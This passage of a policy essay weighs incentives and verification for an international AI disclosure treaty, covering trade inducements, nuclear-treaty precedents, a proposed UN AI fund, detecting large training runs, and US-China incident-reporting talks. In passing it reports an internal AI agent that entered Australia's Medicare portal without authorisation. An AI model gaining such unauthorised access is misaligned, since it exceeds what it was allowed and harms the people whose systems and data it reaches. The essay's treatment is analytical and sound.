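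Disclosure would cost an economy much less than a carbon price, so Nordhaus's reasoning suggests a small tariff might be enough. If members bought half of America's roughly $2 trillion of annual goods exports, a 2 per cent tariff would come to about $20 billion a year. But American objections concern sovereignty and China more than cost, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs of its own. The members would also need an exception to world trade rules, which generally forbid them to treat one WTO member's goods worse than another's.

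The table gives a rough judgement of what each inducement would be worth to the two main frontier states.

| Inducement | Value to the United States | Value to China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that only members receive | High, if it trusts them | High, if it trusts them | Each may doubt the other's reports |
| Access to members' markets | High | Lower, since foreigners can download many Chinese models | Members depend on American AI |
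| Advanced chips | Low, since it already controls much of the supply | High but probably falling | Only Washington could offer them |
| Freedom from members' tariffs | Moderate | Moderate | Retaliation |
| Funding or models for other states | Indirect | Indirect | Frontier states would be expected to pay |

### What the nuclear treaty promised

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful technology to states without nuclear weapons. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

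Many of those states complain that they received too little. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the most sensitive technology, such as equipment for enriching uranium. They had a serious reason, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long objected that exporters set these limits outside the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance also depends largely on voluntary contributions.

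In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction. India could then buy civilian reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the treaty's members had accepted inspections to get the same benefit.

Even so, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. This does not show that Article IV worked, because a country such as Egypt or Indonesia also gains if its neighbours have no nuclear weapons, and that may be reason enough to stay.

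An AI agreement with heavier duties for frontier states would reverse part of this bargain. The United States and China would disclose the most and be expected to supply the money and technology. In return, other states could promise to report large training runs on their territory and guard imported chips against smuggling. "Fullest possible exchange" is too vague to check. A promise to provide a set number of hours of computing time by a set date would be easier to enforce.

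### The Global Fund for AI

*Governing AI for Humanity*, an expert body's 2024 report, proposed a global fund for AI. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for the fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the largest companies, such as Amazon.

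The global AI fund still appears to be only a proposal. The South Centre was asking governments for one in July, and there seems to be no public record of a fund opening or of any government pledging money.

Divided equally among the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven AI initiatives, $3 billion would give each about $25 million. That could pay 100 specialists $50,000 a year for five years, or buy only about 800 advanced chips at $30,000 each. The fund could therefore do much more for regulators than for national AI industries, although many governments would prefer to spend the money on industry.

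The United States and China already offer help on their own terms. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced AI programmes at American development and export agencies, a new World Bank fund, and volunteers to help governments use American systems. In July, President Xi Jinping promised training for developing nations, according to Quartz (2026). A government can accept either offer without joining a treaty, and the donor gains customers or allies without disclosing anything. A UN fund would therefore have to offer something better, perhaps help that does not tie a country to one supplier.

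Quartz reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. If they impose such limits, guaranteed access for treaty members would be worth more to countries with no frontier developer.

### What outsiders can detect

In the two-state example, a member that secretly withheld its important reports would avoid the loss of 3, so it would get 8 (its rival's reports plus the extra benefit) instead of 5. If it would get nothing once the other members found out, it would gain on average by cheating only when the chance of discovery was below three in eight, because 8 × ⅝ = 5.

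Other states can look for signs of cheating without the suspect's cooperation.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and power connections at large sites | What the chips are doing, and chips in ordinary or underground buildings |
| Electricity use | Whether a large site is busy | Whether it is training a model or serving users |
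| Chip shipments | Roughly how many chips a country has imported | Smuggled, rented and home-made chips |
| Released models | What the public version can do | Internal models, and abilities that testers fail to find |

Epoch AI already estimates the power capacity of large data centres from satellite images, partly by identifying their cooling equipment. Whether a training run is visible from outside depends on its size. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 such chips to finish in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, nearly as much as 40,000 American homes.

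A factory can use that much electricity, so a run at this threshold might not stand out, especially if the developer used newer chips or several sites. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 450 megawatts for the same period and would be much harder to hide.

Smuggling makes shipping records less reliable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000, enough for four of these runs at once, but its low estimate would not cover one. Chinese organisations can also rent chips in other countries, and the US Commerce Department has recently added restrictions on this, according to TechRadar.

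Released models are the easiest to study because anyone with access can test them. But the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model, and limits on foreign access would keep outsiders from testing some released models too.

These methods could help states check notices of very large training runs and lists of data centres. They would reveal little about a developer's unpublished test results or its internal use of a model, so rivals would still need inspections to check those.

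### American opposition to global AI rules

The US government has repeatedly rejected the kind of international body that might run an AI treaty. Kratsios told a UN debate in September 2025 that the government rejected all efforts by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

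At the same meeting, Guterres said that countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* also quotes him as saying that governments with the greatest AI capabilities "have the greatest responsibilities to humanity". These remarks come close to a differentiated duty of disclosure based on capability instead of wealth, but they are not legally binding.

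The American position leaves some room for agreements between governments. The day after Trump's speech, Kratsios told the Security Council that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, but he supported international dialogue, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* concludes that Washington wants to minimise the role of international bodies. Washington would be more likely to accept a treaty with a small secretariat and reports sent directly between governments than one with a powerful central agency.

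### What the United States and China have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The United States sent mainly technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China naturally saw American proposals for limits "as being a trap". In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

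The United States and China then held no official AI dialogue for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. The Los Angeles Times attributes the renewed interest to shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities.

At a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms that China agreed to the channel and to another round of talks in November. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

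In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That exchange would cover testing methods, but not necessarily results. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

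Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported no details of their content or timing. Public accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether the planned November round of the dialogue took place.

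In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for a channel to work, both governments would first have to make major developers report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would qualify under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

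The channel could also go unused. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the two leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process". A federal law requiring American developers to report incidents would be much stronger evidence of commitment than another summit announcement.

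The channel fits Barrett's theory because each state gets the other's warnings only by taking part. The channel offers nothing to Australia or Kenya, but such arrangements can grow. The 1988 agreement on missile launch notices covered only the United States and the Soviet Union, and in 2002 more than 90 countries adopted a voluntary code that includes such notices. China has not joined that code, so an arrangement can grow and still leave out an important state.

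### Would heavier duties help a rival?

An American official could object that disclosure would show Chinese developers how far behind they are and which capabilities to pursue, and that any delay before release would give them time to catch up. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September summit's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

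Both countries would be more likely to accept and keep heavier duties if the duties were the same and began on the same day. A training notice would also reveal little, and rivals have exchanged more sensitive figures. In early nuclear arms talks, the Soviet Union would not provide numbers for its own weapons, so negotiators used American estimates. By 1979 it had agreed to exchange official counts.

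Equal duties could still affect the United States and China unequally. Journalists, courts and former employees make it hard for an American company to hide a large project, while a Chinese company may find it easier. The United States might therefore fear that it would comply and China would not. The agreement could begin with reports on data centres and very large training runs, which each side can partly check from outside. It could also let either country suspend its own reports soon after finding that the other had cheated. Test results should come later, because they are more sensitive and harder to verify.

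### Would lighter duties create havens?

The opposite objection is that developers would move to countries with lighter duties. Basing the duties on where training takes place would address moves between treaty members, but a developer could still train in a country outside the treaty, or in one whose government has too few staff to notice the training run.

Moving abroad is expensive for now. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example would cost nearly $1 billion at $30,000 each, and their suppliers would probably know who had bought them. Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. Such a ban would leave fewer possible havens, but his statement conflicts with Kratsios's offer in New Delhi to have American companies build AI infrastructure in partner countries.

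Shipping offers another remedy. Since 1982, a group of mostly European port authorities has inspected visiting ships and detained unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly, which limits the advantage of a flag of convenience. Countries with large markets could similarly apply their disclosure rules to every developer that sells there, though these rules would not cover models that developers use only internally.

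Havens will become harder to prevent as training requires less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, in three years a developer could match today's 32,000-chip run with about 1,200 of the same chips and less than 2 megawatts of electricity. Almost any country could host that, and other governments would probably not detect it from outside.
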